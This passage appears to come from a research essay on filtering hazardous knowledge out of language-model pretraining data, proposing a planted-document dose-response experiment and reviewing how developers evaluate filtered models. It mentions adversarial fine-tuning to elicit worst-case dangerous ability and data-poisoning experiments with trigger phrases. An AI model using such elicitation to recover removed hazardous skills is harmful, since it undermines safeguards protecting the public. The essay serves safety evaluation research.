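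Suppose they invent a device called the Orlin feeder, which supplies sugar syrup to a hive. Refilling it takes eight steps, and each step involves a choice among four equally plausible actions, such as which valve to close first. A model that has never trained on text about the feeder would get all eight right by luck once in 65,536 attempts. The experiment could then work as follows:

1. Write many descriptions of the procedure in different styles, including manual pages, forum posts and diary entries, and set some aside for measuring loss.
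2. Train models of several sizes with *k* of the other documents mixed into ordinary text, where *k* is 0, 1, 3, 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000.
3. Measure each model's loss on the reserved descriptions and on beekeeping text in general.
4. Ask each model to give the steps in order, and to work out which step someone got wrong when the feeder leaks. No document should state the answer to the second task.

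One model can learn about many devices, so a single training run can cover every dose. With 80 invented devices, ten at each dose, that run gives the whole curve for one model size. A second run with the doses swapped among the devices would show whether some were just easier to learn. A separate run for every dose would be expensive, since each of the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance* took about 15,600 chip-hours, or roughly $62,000 at $4 per chip-hour.

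The results might fit a standard dose-response curve,

success rate = S × kʰ / (kʰ + k₅₀ʰ),

where S is the highest success rate the model reaches, k₅₀ is the number of documents that gets it halfway there, and *h* sets how abruptly the skill appears. The useful number is k₅₀, because it translates into a requirement for the filter. If the full collection has 20,000 documents about a procedure and k₅₀ is 100, the filter has to catch more than 99.5% of them to keep the model below the halfway point. If a larger model trains on ten times as much text and has a k₅₀ of 50, the requirement rises to 99.975%. Measuring k₅₀ at several sizes would therefore test the U-shaped conjecture, the idea that large filtered models eventually catch up by learning from what the filter missed.

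The same experiment would also test whether loss is a good measure of the skill. Suppose models could refill the feeder at some dose, but their loss on the reserved descriptions was still close to that of models with no planted documents. High loss would then be poor evidence that the skill was missing. If loss always fell well before the skill appeared, a drop in loss would be a useful early warning. Loss on general beekeeping text would probably barely change at any dose.

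*How to inject knowledge efficiently?* (2025) reports the published experiment closest to this design. Models of several sizes were trained on text with simple factual statements inserted between 10 and 10,000 times each, then tested on how well they recalled the facts. The larger models needed fewer insertions to reach their best recall, which is consistent with k₅₀ falling as models grow. But the statements came from fixed templates, each giving a single fact, and recalling a fact is much easier than carrying out a procedure.

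*FictionalQA* (2025) compares loss with performance. Training on invented documents lowered the models' loss on answers to questions about them and improved their multiple-choice scores, while training on ordinary web text alone did neither. Some of the larger models scored above chance before training on any of the invented documents, so they could guess some of the answers. The design therefore needs a control with no exposure to those documents. The developers of *Gaperon* (2025), a set of French and English models, also planted fictional facts during pretraining, partly to study the effects of repetition and model size, but left the analysis for later.

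None of the three includes a test of a multi-step procedure. The data-poisoning experiments varied model size and the number of planted documents, but they trained models to react to a trigger phrase rather than teaching them a skill.

Because no other text in the collection is related to an invented device, the experiment would measure learning from missed examples but not reconstruction from neighbouring subjects. To test reconstruction as well, researchers could invent a family of devices that work on similar principles, remove every document about one of them and test whether the model could operate it anyway. They could also run the planted documents through a real classifier and include in training only those the classifier missed, which may be unusual in ways that affect the results.

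### What a run of failures can rule out

Suppose a filtered model tries a task 300 times and never succeeds. Its true success rate could still be close to 1%. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

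A convenient approximation is 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand takes about 3,000 failures without a success.

Whether a 1% success rate matters depends on how easily a user can try again and recognise a correct answer. At that rate, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one correct answer. A beekeeper could try each suggestion and see whether the bees stay, but with many tasks the user can't tell which answer is right. On a set of difficult biology questions, Opus 4 averaged 45% but reached 81% when Anthropic counted the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic preferred the average because a malicious user couldn't check the answers.

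The calculation assumes that the 300 attempts are independent, which they rarely are. If researchers sample 30 answers to each of 10 prompts, a model that fails on a prompt once will probably fail on it again. With a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same prompt, the 300 attempts give only as much information as about 19 independent ones, and the true rate could be as high as 14%. Using 300 different prompts is better.

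Chance-level exam scores have a similar limit. A model that scored exactly 25% on the 1,076 completion questions could still know the answers to around 37 of them (3% or 4%), because the sampling error is about that large. The score can't show whether those answers include the ones a developer most wanted to remove.

Even many failed attempts to elicit an ability don't rule out success with a method the testers didn't try. O'Brien and colleagues write that their attacks give only a lower bound on how badly a model could behave, and a better prompt or different further training might succeed where theirs failed.

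### Which models to compare

A filtered model's score means little on its own. Comparing it with the scores of three other models would help, provided all four models get the same later training, prompts, tools and number of attempts.

| Comparison model | What it helps to establish | Result that would weaken a claim of removal |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, same size | Whether a model of this size can do the task | It fails too |
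| Perfectly filtered, same size | How far general skill and related text can take a model | The filtered model does clearly better |
| Unfiltered, smaller, same loss on the subject | Whether loss predicts ability in filtered models | The filtered model does clearly better |

Researchers often train an unfiltered model because studies of filtering need a baseline. A perfectly filtered model is harder to make from real text, though Roland and colleagues came close by removing whole collections of papers. It is easy to make for an invented procedure, because a model given a dose of zero is trained on no text about the procedure.

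The comparison with a smaller model is the most relevant to loss but also the least practical. The smaller model has to be large enough to do the task at least some of the time, and the filtered model must be larger than that. In the medical experiments by Rathi and Radford, document filtering has a compute penalty of about 30, which makes the filtered model about 5.5 times as large as the baseline with the same loss. If the smaller model needed 7 billion parameters to do the task, the filtered one would need about 38 billion, or nearly 600 billion with token removal's penalty of 7,000. These sizes are rough because the penalty changes with scale, but they help explain why the comparison is missing from the literature.

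### What developers report

Developers test their finished models much more thoroughly than academic groups can, but we can learn little about filtering from the published results. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, from August 2025, are the clearest example. OpenAI reused filters it had built for GPT-4o to remove harmful content, especially hazardous biology, from the models' pretraining text. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's accompanying paper, reports that the company also reduced several biology-related datasets by about half.

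To estimate the worst case, OpenAI trained the larger model to comply with dangerous requests, browse the web and answer questions using expert biology data. It then ran the troubleshooting tests and several others. The model stayed below the level OpenAI classes as High, and on most tests at least one existing open model did about as well. This is useful evidence about the risk of releasing the model, but it doesn't show how much the filter contributed, because the comparison was with human experts and other companies' models, which differ from gpt-oss in many other ways. Browsing also makes the effect of filtering harder to detect. On the long-answer questions, the OpenAI models could browse but the competing open models could not.

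In describing the training data, Anthropic's system card for Opus 4 has one general sentence about filtering, which mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods", including deduplication and classification. The card doesn't name any subject that the company filtered out. Extensive biology tests couldn't rule out the level of ability that concerned Anthropic, so it released the model with stricter protections as a precaution. The model had search and research tools for the knowledge questions, so those questions measured what it could do with help.

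The descriptions hadn't become much more specific by 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, reports tests of the model's abilities related to chemical and biological weapons and concludes that it doesn't advance the frontier beyond Anthropic's most capable model. Like the 2025 results, this conclusion is about a finished model. Anthropic again says that the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September, went through "several data cleaning and filtering methods".

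O'Brien and colleagues complained in 2025 that no company that mentioned filtering had explained its method, said how much it removed or measured the effect precisely. They attribute the secrecy about pretraining to competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found that model cards still often left out how much data the developer had filtered and how much compute it had spent on filtering, which makes comparisons difficult. The review also lists as an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge in practical settings from text that has passed a filter.

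A developer deciding whether to release a model may not need to know what the filter contributed, as long as the finished model passes its tests. Other developers need to know this to decide whether filtering is worth doing. Training an unfiltered version of a frontier model for comparison would be extremely expensive and would create the model the developer wanted to avoid. Pairs of smaller models, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, would be much cheaper, and Chen and colleagues have already published results from such pairs at Anthropic. Giving longer tasks, with and without documents, to pairs large enough to do them would show much more than another set of exam scores.
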